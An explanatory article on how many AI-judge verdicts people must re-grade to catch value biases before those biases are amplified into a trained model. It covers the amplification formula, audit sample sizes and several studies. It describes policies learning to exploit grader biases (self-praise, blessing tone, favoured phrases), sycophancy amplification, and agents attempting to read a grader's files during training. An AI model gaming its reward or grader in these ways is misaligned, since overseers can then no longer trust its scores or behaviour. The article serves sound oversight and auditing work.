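# Human Spot-Audits of AI-Graded Training Data and Their Statistical Power

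## What is a human spot-audit of an AI judge?

A large language model first learns to continue text. Its developer then trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. This later phase, called post-training, needs a signal of which responses are better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compared responses and the developer trained the model towards the ones they chose. Increasingly, a second language model compares the responses instead.

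That second model is the *judge*, and the model in training is the *policy*. A *verdict* is one grading decision by the judge, either a score for a single response or a choice between two. In a human *spot-audit*, people re-grade a sample of verdicts to check that the judge is not teaching unintended preferences to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that training now targets the probability that the judge prefers one response to another, instead of the probability that a person does, so a bias in the judge can distort the objective itself.

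### How a verdict becomes training signal

The oldest route runs through preference labels. The judge reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, it picks in the light of a written principle. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. The developer can use the labels to train a reward model, a network that assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Training minimises

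−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model thus learns to rank responses as the judge did, and it then scores what the policy writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy itself, so that chosen responses become more probable relative to rejected ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists several public datasets with such labels. In one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness.

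A rubric breaks a verdict into a checklist, usually specific to one prompt. The judge marks the response against each item, and the combined score serves as a reward. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a user who wants five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five items are hard rules, such as that the response names exactly five artefacts, and five are principles, such as that the language is engaging and stimulates curiosity. The judge has almost no latitude in counting the artefacts but a good deal in deciding whether the language is engaging.

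In reinforcement learning proper, the policy writes fresh responses throughout training and the judge scores each one. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used eight attempts per prompt and a judge that scored each from 0 to 9. GRPO turns the score r_i of attempt i into an advantage

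A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the eight scores. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. Suppose seven attempts score 6.0 and the eighth scores 6.1. The eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, exactly as if the eighth had scored 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When the attempts are otherwise level, a very slight lean in the judge therefore sets the direction of the update. Gaps of a tenth of a point do arise: Liu and colleagues took as reward the average of all possible scores, weighted by the judge's own probabilities, and not a whole number.

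Large developers train this way too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes graders at OpenAI as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### Where people can re-grade

People can test the judge on a fixed set of responses before training starts. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this for Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They used a test set that already had human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Errors that all go in one direction indicate a bias, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

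Such a check covers only the responses in the test set, and the policy soon writes different ones. Lee and colleagues therefore also had two annotators label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of training. Auditing a run in progress is awkward because each verdict takes effect at once, and by the time a re-grade comes back two days later, the policy has changed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit round every one to three days during reinforcement learning, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. To keep up that pace, the developers checked logs for problems such as attempts to read the grader's files, and closely examined only the three best sessions in each training environment. The routine did not include human re-grading of a sample of verdicts.

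A finished preference dataset is easier to audit because it doesn't change, and the developer can remove or relabel bad verdicts before any policy learns from them. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of automatic grammar correction, four annotators judged 100 pairs that language-model judges had already compared. On the pairs kept for training, where the judges had been unanimous, the labels matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases. The researchers also suspected that the judges favoured corrections that rewrite the sentence. People chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the judges 66.7%, so any bias the judges showed in this small sample was against rewrites.

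What the reviewer sees also matters. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments in US rulemaking, one annotator checked whether the model's label for each item was right, with the label in view. The annotator agreed with the label on 97 of the 102 items they could decide. *DOCKET* calls this a verification check, as distinct from a blind re-annotation, in which the reviewer grades without knowing the label. Seeing the label may make the reviewer more likely to agree with it, so a high agreement rate from a verification check is weaker evidence than the same rate from a blind re-annotation. The spot-audits in the running example below are blind.

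### Why only a fraction

If people re-graded everything, the judge would be unnecessary. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment from a frontier model costs less than one cent. The gap looks wider than it did in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one, though the two estimates cover different tasks. Specialised judges can be even cheaper. Lee and colleagues re-scored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for 14 cents in total.

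People also label slowly. At an assumed 120 pairs a day, one person would need more than 800 working days to label 100,000 pairs. In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe human annotation as expensive and hard to obtain in large quantities, and they used GPT-4o for most of the labelling of their Chinese preference dataset.

### Value bias, rare and diffuse

Judges make mistakes of many kinds, and most of them are no threat to anyone's values. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

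score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise tends to cancel over many verdicts because it has no particular direction, but bias remains, and a policy under training can learn to exploit it. The researchers' examples of bias include preferences for particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing and responses that praise themselves.

A *value bias* is a narrower kind of bias, in which the judge systematically favors some attitude, tone or priority that the grading instructions do not call for. Favoring flattery would count as a value bias, but favoring bullet points normally would not. Value biases can appear in the data in two quite different ways.

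A *rare bias* affects only a small share of verdicts but completely determines the ones it affects. For example, a judge might grade sensibly except when a user asks whether to report wrongdoing at work, in which case it always picks the response that counsels loyalty to the employer, however poor that response is otherwise. Few prompts raise this question, so nearly every verdict in the dataset is sound. A reviewer who happens to draw a biased verdict has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

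A *diffuse bias* slightly skews many verdicts without making any single one plainly wrong. Suppose a judge slightly favors deference. Given two responses of about equal quality, it picks the more deferential one 53 times in 100, where people would split evenly. Each of those 53 choices is defensible on its own, so the bias shows only in the count, and a reviewer who reads the verdicts one at a time may never notice it.

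### The running example

Suppose an AI judge has produced a dataset of 100,000 pairwise verdicts, and human reviewers would disagree with 25% of them for ordinary reasons. An audited verdict that a reviewer disagrees with is called a *discordant verdict*.

The assumed 25% disagreement rate is a round number with some support. On the benchmark that Wen and colleagues built from human comparisons, one of the strongest language-model judges agreed with people on 75.5% of pairs from public prompts and 73.1% of pairs from real users' instructions. GPT-4o agreed on 64.0% and 72.7%. These are 2024 models working in Chinese, and the rate varies by judge. A reward model that the same team trained on its own preference dataset reached 83% to 86%. The grammar-correction figure of 77.4% comes from a different task and different judges, but it is still close to the 75% agreement assumed here.

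Two audits of this dataset recur below. The *audit rate* is the share of all verdicts that people re-grade, and the *audit count* is the number they re-grade. The table also includes an illustrative rare bias that decides one verdict in a thousand, and its costs are based on $1 per human re-grade.

| Audit rate | Audit count | Expected ordinary discordant verdicts | Expected verdicts decided by the rare bias | Cost |
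|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 250 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | about 1,250 | 5 | $5,000 |

The one verdict that matters is mixed in with about 250 disagreements that have nothing to do with values. Some of those disagreements come from noise in the reviewers' own judgments. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. An audit therefore uses noisy human judgments to look for a consistent error in the AI judge.

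*Statistical power* is the probability that an audit of a given size detects a bias of a given size. At 80% power, an audit misses the bias one time in five when the judge has it. Power means little without a limit on false alarms, because a rule that declared every judge biased would have 100% power. Statisticians usually fix the false-alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then calculate the power a sample gives.

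For a random sample from a large dataset, power depends almost entirely on the audit count rather than the rate, just as an opinion poll of a given size is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. Two studies illustrate this, though both used judges for evaluation and neither trained a model on the verdicts. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), researchers re-graded 272 of the judges' results, a random 20%. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), reviewers re-graded 198 of one model's outputs, or 5%. The first rate is four times the second, but the first count is only about 1.4 times the second. A 1% audit in the running example would cover more items than both of these audits combined.

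### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published an audit rate for its own production training in the research literature. System cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models, might also include one. Lambert describes the industry's best practices in this area as more opaque than the academic work, and adds that companies often regard human data as a major technical advantage, which gives them a reason not to disclose how they use it.

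The research papers offer partial substitutes. Lee and colleagues had humans label 200 responses. One of their training runs produced 76,800 responses, so the audit rate would be about 0.26% even if all 200 came from a single run. Wen and colleagues published 37,618 human comparisons and 332,370 by GPT-4o, so humans made about a tenth of the comparisons. But the human comparisons were used mainly to train a reward model, which then filtered the GPT-4o comparisons, rather than to audit them.

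*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a large pipeline. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and covered roughly a million pairs, annotators verified some labels under a strict protocol, and language models produced the rest using the human-verified examples as a guide. After each round the team checked its work against an internal human-labelled set, but the pipeline went ahead whatever the scores were. In a test on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. The second stage extended the labelling to tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation, so its audit rate was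 zero.

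## How much does a small bias in the judge change the model it trains?

An audit has high power to detect a large bias but low power to detect a small one. Before choosing how many verdicts to audit, a developer therefore has to decide how small a bias still matters, which depends on whether training amplifies it. If the policy becomes only as biased as the judge, a bias that affects one verdict in a hundred is hardly worth finding, but if training amplifies that bias, it could completely change how the policy answers.

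### A value bias in ten reward models

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the starting model's values survive this training. They compared ten leading, publicly downloadable reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

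Christian and colleagues' method, exhaustive token search, works because a reward model can score any response, even a single token. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word.) The researcher poses a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Because this involves no sampling, the resulting ranking can't miss the extremes. To save computation across ten models and 54 versions of the question, they scored only words from psychologists' dictionaries of value terms.

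One of these dictionaries separates words of agency, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family"). When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked about the worst thing, so the models weren't just favouring the same words regardless of the question. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages differed by that many standard deviations. If two bell-shaped distributions are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

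The difference is easier to see at the top of the ranking. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. These results show that the two families differ on something that wasn't part of the grading task, but not which family is closer to what people want.

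The difference comes from the starting models. One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" first. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward training.

They then tested how much preference data it takes to remove the difference by training their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, about the size of the dataset in the running example. Training for longer on the same data did not substitute for more data. In a run on 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Reward models built on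 Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the others. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The method used to train those two is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the starting model's leanings.

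The Llama-based and Gemma-based models learned from the same pairs, so an auditor could not have found the difference between them by re-grading those pairs. To find it, people would have to re-grade the reward model's own verdicts.

Christian and colleagues measured scores but did not train policies with them. They also report their effect size in ranks rather than units of reward, so it doesn't translate directly into a change in behaviour. Estimating that change requires a model of how reward affects a policy during training.

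### The amplification formula

In the standard set-up, the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. For a prompt x, training maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and r is the judge's score. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The coefficient β sets the price of moving, so a small β lets the policy chase reward more freely.

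*EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's responses to individual users, includes a short derivation of the best possible policy. The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the optimum no shift of probability from one response to another can improve the total. This requires r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) to take the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

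where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Now suppose the judge adds a bonus b to every response with some feature, such as a deferential tone, and otherwise scores quality correctly. Each response with the feature gains an extra factor of exp(b/β), and the others gain nothing. Dividing the total probability of responses with the feature by the total for those without it cancels Z(x), which leaves

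odds with the biased judge = exp(b/β) × odds with an unbiased judge.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the same factor for a bias that stress might cause in human raters, and note that nobody has measured the effect's size in real systems. Collecting more labels would not help, because such a bias, unlike noise, doesn't average out. The problem is at least as bad with an AI judge, because every verdict comes from the same model.

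If β = 0.02 and a feature would appear in 1% of responses under an unbiased judge, its starting odds are 1 to 99. A bonus of 0.05 multiplies those odds by exp(2.5), or about 12, which raises the feature's share to about 11% of responses. A bonus of 0.01 multiplies them by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which raises the share to only about 1.6%. A bonus five times as large therefore adds about sixteen times as many percentage points. The table extends the calculation to other bonuses and starting shares with the same β.

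| Bonus b | Odds multiplied by | Share if 0.1% without the bias | Share if 1% without the bias | Share if 50% without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 62% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 1.2% | 11% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 148 | 13% | 60% | 99% |

The effect of the bonus depends only on the ratio b/β. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.02, a bonus of 0.05 would have the same effect as a bonus of 0.01 in the table. But GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation before the KL penalty applies. When that standard deviation is 0.1, a bonus of 0.05 counts as roughly 0.5.

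### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that training reaches its optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, and only when they run close to convergence with a sufficiently flexible model. The formula also assumes that the bonus is the same for every response with the feature. Taking the starting share from the original model further assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality, because otherwise even an unbiased judge would make it more or less common.

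Shapira and colleagues derive a version that drops the constant bonus. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that have the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses and m₀ the average over the rest. The share then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

If the judge gives a small constant bonus b to a feature unrelated to quality, training changes how often the model shows that feature by roughly (b/β) × p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows it and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The change is therefore small in absolute terms when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the feature. In experiments on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that the reward gap between responses that agree with a user's false belief and responses that correct it predicted whether training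 made a model more or less sycophantic, meaning inclined to endorse such beliefs.

Because of the exponential, training can also favor a feature that the judge scores lower on average. Suppose all responses without the feature score 0.55, while 95% of responses with it score 0.50 and 5% score 0.70, for an average of 0.51. With β = 0.02, the few high scores dominate m₁, and training multiplies the odds of the feature by about 90. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. In this example, an audit that reported only the judge's average lean would get the direction of the effect wrong.

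### From rewards to verdicts

Auditors see the judge's pairwise choices but not the reward bonus those choices produce. The bonus can be calculated from the reward model's training objective, which fits σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) to the share of verdicts that go each way. In the running example, the judge picks the more deferential of two equally good responses 53 times in 100. A reward model that reproduces this rate gives deference a bonus of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

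With β = 0.1, that bonus multiplies the odds of a deferential response by 3.3, so a policy that would otherwise be deferential half the time becomes deferential 77% of the time. With β = 0.02, the multiplier is about 400, so a judge bias of three verdicts in a hundred could make practically every response deferential.

If the developer will tolerate at most a doubling of the odds, the largest acceptable bonus is β log 2. A judge with this bonus picks the deferential response 51.7 times in 100 when β = 0.1, and 50.3 times in 100 when β = 0.02. If the formula holds, an audit has to detect a bias of between a third of a percentage point and two percentage points, in data where people and the judge disagree on a quarter of verdicts anyway.

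### Training on a judge with a known bias

How closely real training follows the formula is an empirical question, and with an ordinary judge it is hard to answer because nobody knows the true bias. Wang and colleagues, whose split of a score into quality, bias and noise appeared earlier, got round this with CHERRL, an experimental environment in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores each response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the response has a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

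clean score + α × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not),

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean score still comes from an AI judge, so it is clean only in the sense that it lacks the added bonus. When two of the researchers graded a sample by hand, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. For each task they tried four biases: towards particular words, a fixed layout, a warm or blessing tone, and self-praise. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which the policy's average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses that showed the feature had both crossed a threshold. The thresholds for the average bonus ran from 0.08 to 0.12, so roughly a fifth of all responses received the bonus at onset.

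| Added bias | Task | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | Instructions | none | – |
| Layout | Health | none | – |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature among successful responses divided by the odds among unsuccessful ones, measured before exploitation began. A value above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often. Within each task, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, it spreads with them, so the policy receives the bonus early and often. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the clean score worked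 against it for hundreds of steps.

This pattern rests on only three biases per task, so it may not hold generally. The ratio is also noisy. For the word bias on health questions, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across runs that differed only in α. The ratio also doesn't determine the onset across tasks. In one run, the layout bias on instructions had a ratio of 0.95 but still took 262 steps to set in.

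In the two settings without an onset, the clean and biased rewards stayed close together throughout training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the policy closed an instruction-following answer with a blessing or put a medical answer in the favoured layout, which left it almost no chance to learn that doing so earned a higher reward. They expect that longer training might have changed this, but did not test it.

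Once exploitation began, the rate of the favoured behaviour rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in almost every run. The layout bias on instructions was the exception, apparently because the layout was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

The bias also made the policy less capable. The starting model scored 42.8 on a benchmark of health questions. Training it with the clean judge raised the score to 47.4, but training it with the self-praise bonus instead lowered the score to 36.1.

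The researchers then varied the size of the bonus, α. For the word bias on health questions, which favoured closings like "feel free to ask", onset came at step 133 with α = 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For the layout bias on instructions, the steps were 316, 301 and 262. More than tripling the bonus cut the time to onset by about half in the first case and about a sixth in the second. The size of the bonus made even less difference after onset. The layout bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses at every value of α.

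These figures don't contradict the formula, in which the bonus appears in an exponential, because the formula describes where training ends and the figures describe how fast it gets there. GRPO also explains some of the flatness, because it ignores the size of the bonus when attempts would otherwise score the same.

A larger limitation is that even the smallest bonus, 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, is six times the 0.05 in the worked example. CHERRL shows that a policy can find and exploit a strong bias within a few hundred steps, but it has no runs with the slight biases that make auditing hard. Wang and colleagues also don't report the KL coefficient, so the runs can't test exp(b/β) directly. They built an AI agent that looks for the onset of exploitation in training logs, which is relevant to the later discussion of how to search for unknown biases.

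### A strong bias that barely reached the policy

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) got a very different result in *Behavioral Canaries* while studying another problem, how outsiders could test whether a company had trained on its users' private documents. They plant a rare marker in some documents and give slightly better feedback when the response to a marked document includes an odd piece of text, such as a meaningless string of capital letters. If the company trains on these interactions, its model should become a little more likely to produce that text when the marker is present.

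The planted examples made up 1% of the training data. The reward model clearly learned the preference. When the marker was present, it scored a response with the string 0.48 higher on one dataset and 0.53 higher on the other. In the final policy, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12. Chen and colleagues divide these increases by the reward differences to conclude that 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias reached the policy, and they describe reinforcement learning as a lossy transmission process.

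The ratio needs careful interpretation because it divides a log-probability by a reward, which has different units. A log-probability increase of 0.08 means that the string became about 8% more likely. Comparing that increase with the formula's prediction is more informative. The KL coefficients were 0.01 with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.04 with GRPO. Taken at face value, the formula predicts that a bonus of 0.48, divided by the GRPO coefficient of 0.04, would raise the log-probability by about 12. The observed shift was over a hundred times smaller, so training in this experiment stopped far short of the optimum.

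Several features of the design may explain this. Training made a single pass through the data. A language model almost never writes a random string of capitals unprompted, so Chen and colleagues had to add an explicit instruction to the training queries to make the policy produce it often enough to be rewarded. They left that instruction out of the test queries, so they measured only what the policy had learned beyond following the instruction. The effect was also weaker when the examples carrying the marker made up 0.5% of the data, and it almost disappeared at 0.1%.

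### When to expect amplification

CHERRL and the canary experiment used bonuses of similar nominal size and got opposite results, so the size of the bias can't explain the difference. In the CHERRL runs where the policy learned to exploit the bonus, the bonus was available on every prompt, the policy could get it with ordinary phrases it sometimes used anyway, and training lasted hundreds of steps. In the canary experiment, the bonus applied to one example in a hundred and rewarded a string the policy would hardly ever write, and training made only one pass through the data. Amplification is therefore most likely when the policy already shows the favoured behaviour occasionally, when many prompts reward it, and when it tends to accompany good answers. A weak KL penalty and long training increase the amplification. A bias towards something rare, difficult or at odds with the task will mostly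 fade, at least in a short run.

By these criteria, the slight preference for deference in the running example is a strong candidate for amplification. Every assistant defers sometimes, nearly every conversation leaves room for more deference, and deferential answers are often good. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Under the formula with β = 0.02, a 53-to-47 tilt multiplies the odds of deference by about 400. If the policy instead absorbed the tilt at the rate Chen and colleagues measured, the odds would rise by about 2%. A developer planning a long training run has more reason to fear an effect near the upper figure, and should size the audit to detect a tilt of a point or two.

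The effect of the bias towards loyalty to an employer is harder to predict. On the prompts it affects, the judge's preference is absolute, so b/β is large, and the policy can easily write advice of either kind. But the bias decides only one verdict in a thousand, and at that rate the canary signal almost vanished. The canary signal rewarded an arbitrary string, though, whereas a policy will produce advice to stay loyal without being prompted to. The canary result therefore doesn't rule out that a hundred consistent verdicts in 100,000 would be enough to teach the bias.

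## How many verdicts must people re-grade to find a rare bias?

If a hundred verdicts in 100,000 are enough to teach the policy loyalty to employers, an audit has to draw at least one of those hundred to find the bias. Let p be the share of verdicts that the bias decides, and n the number of verdicts that people re-grade, picked at random. One draw misses the bias with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

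chance of drawing at least one biased verdict = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Accountants use the same calculation to look for fraudulent entries and call it discovery sampling. In the running example, p is 0.1%, so an audit of 1,000 verdicts has a 63% chance of drawing at least one biased verdict, and an audit of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it to put an upper limit on an unknown rate. If n checks find no cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. So even if an audit of 1,000 verdicts finds no cases, the bias could still decide up to 0.3% of the dataset, or 300 verdicts out of 100,000.

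Vets have worked on the same problem for four decades, because countries that trade in livestock want to show that their herds are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that no sample can prove this. Vets therefore choose a design prevalence, a low level that the infection would reach if it were present, and calculate the chance that a sample would miss it at that level. An auditor likewise has to choose p, the share of verdicts that the bias would affect, before working out n, the number of verdicts to re-grade.

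*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out that a sample with no positives supports the claim that prevalence is below the chosen level, but one positive doesn't show that it is above. One bad verdict is even weaker evidence of bias in a judge, since every judge makes some mistakes. An auditor who wants to see three biased verdicts before suspecting a pattern needs about 6.3/p re-grades for a 95% chance of finding them, roughly twice as many as for finding one.

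### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

The formula assumes that reviewers could draw the same verdict more than once. In practice they don't, so they need slightly fewer verdicts than it gives. To have a 95% chance of finding a bias that decides 1% of verdicts, they need to re-grade 258 verdicts from a dataset of 1,000, 294 from 10,000, 298 from 100,000 and 299 from a million. For a survey of African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste, *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculated that 29 samples from a population of 5,000 would detect a prevalence of 10%. The simple formula, which ignores population size, also gives 29.

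A fixed audit rate is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts people should re-grade. At a rate of 1%, reviewers would re-grade 100 verdicts from a dataset of 10,000 and have a 63% chance of drawing at least one decided by the same 1% bias. From a dataset of a million, they would re-grade 10,000, over thirty times as many as they need.

Reviewers must re-grade more verdicts if they save time by picking a few prompts and re-grading ten verdicts on each. Verdicts on the same prompt are not independent. They resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction for animals from the same herd, which is to multiply the count by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number taken from each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With ten verdicts per prompt and ρ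 = 0.2, the count rises from 299 to about 840.

### Reviewers who miss some biased verdicts

A reviewer may miss the bias in a verdict. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reviewer marks a biased verdict as wrong. Each re-grade then catches the bias with probability ps, so ps replaces p in the formula. Halving s has the same effect as halving p, the share of biased verdicts. The table gives the number of re-grades needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one biased verdict.

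| Share of verdicts the bias decides | Biased verdicts in 100,000 | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 30,000 | about 60,000 | about 150,000 |

The last row is for a very large dataset. If a dataset had 100,000 verdicts and ten were biased, reviewers who never missed a biased verdict would need fewer re-grades, about 25,900, because the sample would be a sizeable part of the dataset. Reviewers who caught one in five biased verdicts could re-grade all 100,000 and still have an 11% chance of catching none.

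These figures apply only if reviewers have an independent chance of noticing the bias in each biased verdict. If all the reviewers share the judge's preference, s is close to zero and extra re-grades barely help.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same arithmetic to research work. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research at a developer and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, to check that somebody understands the work. If nobody does, releases that depend on it stop. Their table gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure:

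| Chance of finding a failure | If 25% of the work would fail | If 10% would fail | If 5% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 45 |
| 99% | 17 | 44 | 90 |

Bodkin and colleagues need few audits because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives about 4,600 audits for 99% detection, each with a meeting of up to ninety minutes. When failures are rarer, they recommend using signs of risk to choose what to audit. Their calculation also assumes that auditors recognize the failures they audit, which is plausible after an hour of questioning. A reviewer who disagrees with a judge's verdict has much less evidence for deciding whether the judge was wrong.

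### Ordinary disagreement hides the bias

In the running example, reviewers disagree with 25% of verdicts for ordinary reasons. If a bias causes disagreement on another 1%, re-grading 299 verdicts produces about 75 ordinary disagreements and about three from the bias. Counting the disagreements doesn't distinguish those three from the other 75.

Vets usually ignore false positives because, as Meletis and colleagues explain, they follow up every positive test for an absent or rare infection until they confirm it or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when a disease is endemic or when nobody does confirmatory tests. Both problems arise in auditing an AI judge, since reviewers often disagree with it and no confirmatory test can tell a biased verdict from a careless one. The nearest substitute is to test a suspected bias directly. A reviewer who thinks the judge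 favours loyalty to employers can write fifty new prompts about wrongdoing at work and see which responses it picks, at less than a cent per verdict. However, the reviewer must first come to suspect that bias from three cases among 78.

Without follow-up, the only evidence is the overall rate of disagreement, which the bias raises from 25% to 26%. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the audit needs

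n = (1.96 √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 √(0.26 × 0.74))² / 0.01²,

or about 14,800 re-grades, some fifty times the 299 from discovery sampling. Because the difference in rates appears squared in the denominator, rarer biases are far worse. A bias that decides 0.1% of verdicts would take about 1.5 million re-grades, fifteen times as many as the dataset has verdicts.

Even 14,800 is optimistic, because it holds only if the developer already knows that the ordinary rate is exactly 25%. If the developer has to estimate that rate from a comparison sample without the bias, people must re-grade about 29,800 verdicts in each of the two samples. A fair comparison sample is also hard to find. On the Chinese benchmark behind the 25% assumption, the same judge's agreement with people differed by 2.4 percentage points between two sources of prompts, more than twice the shift the bias produces.

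When a single positive could be false, vets set a cut-point, a number of positives above which they no longer declare a population free of disease. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a survey that tests 500 people for tapeworm infection must find fewer than 15 positives to support a prevalence below 1%. A survey of 500 pigs, which uses a more specific test, must find fewer than 8. Planners who think the test is less specific than it is will set the cut-point too high and may declare an infected region free of disease. In the same way, an auditor who overestimates ordinary disagreement would pass a biased judge.

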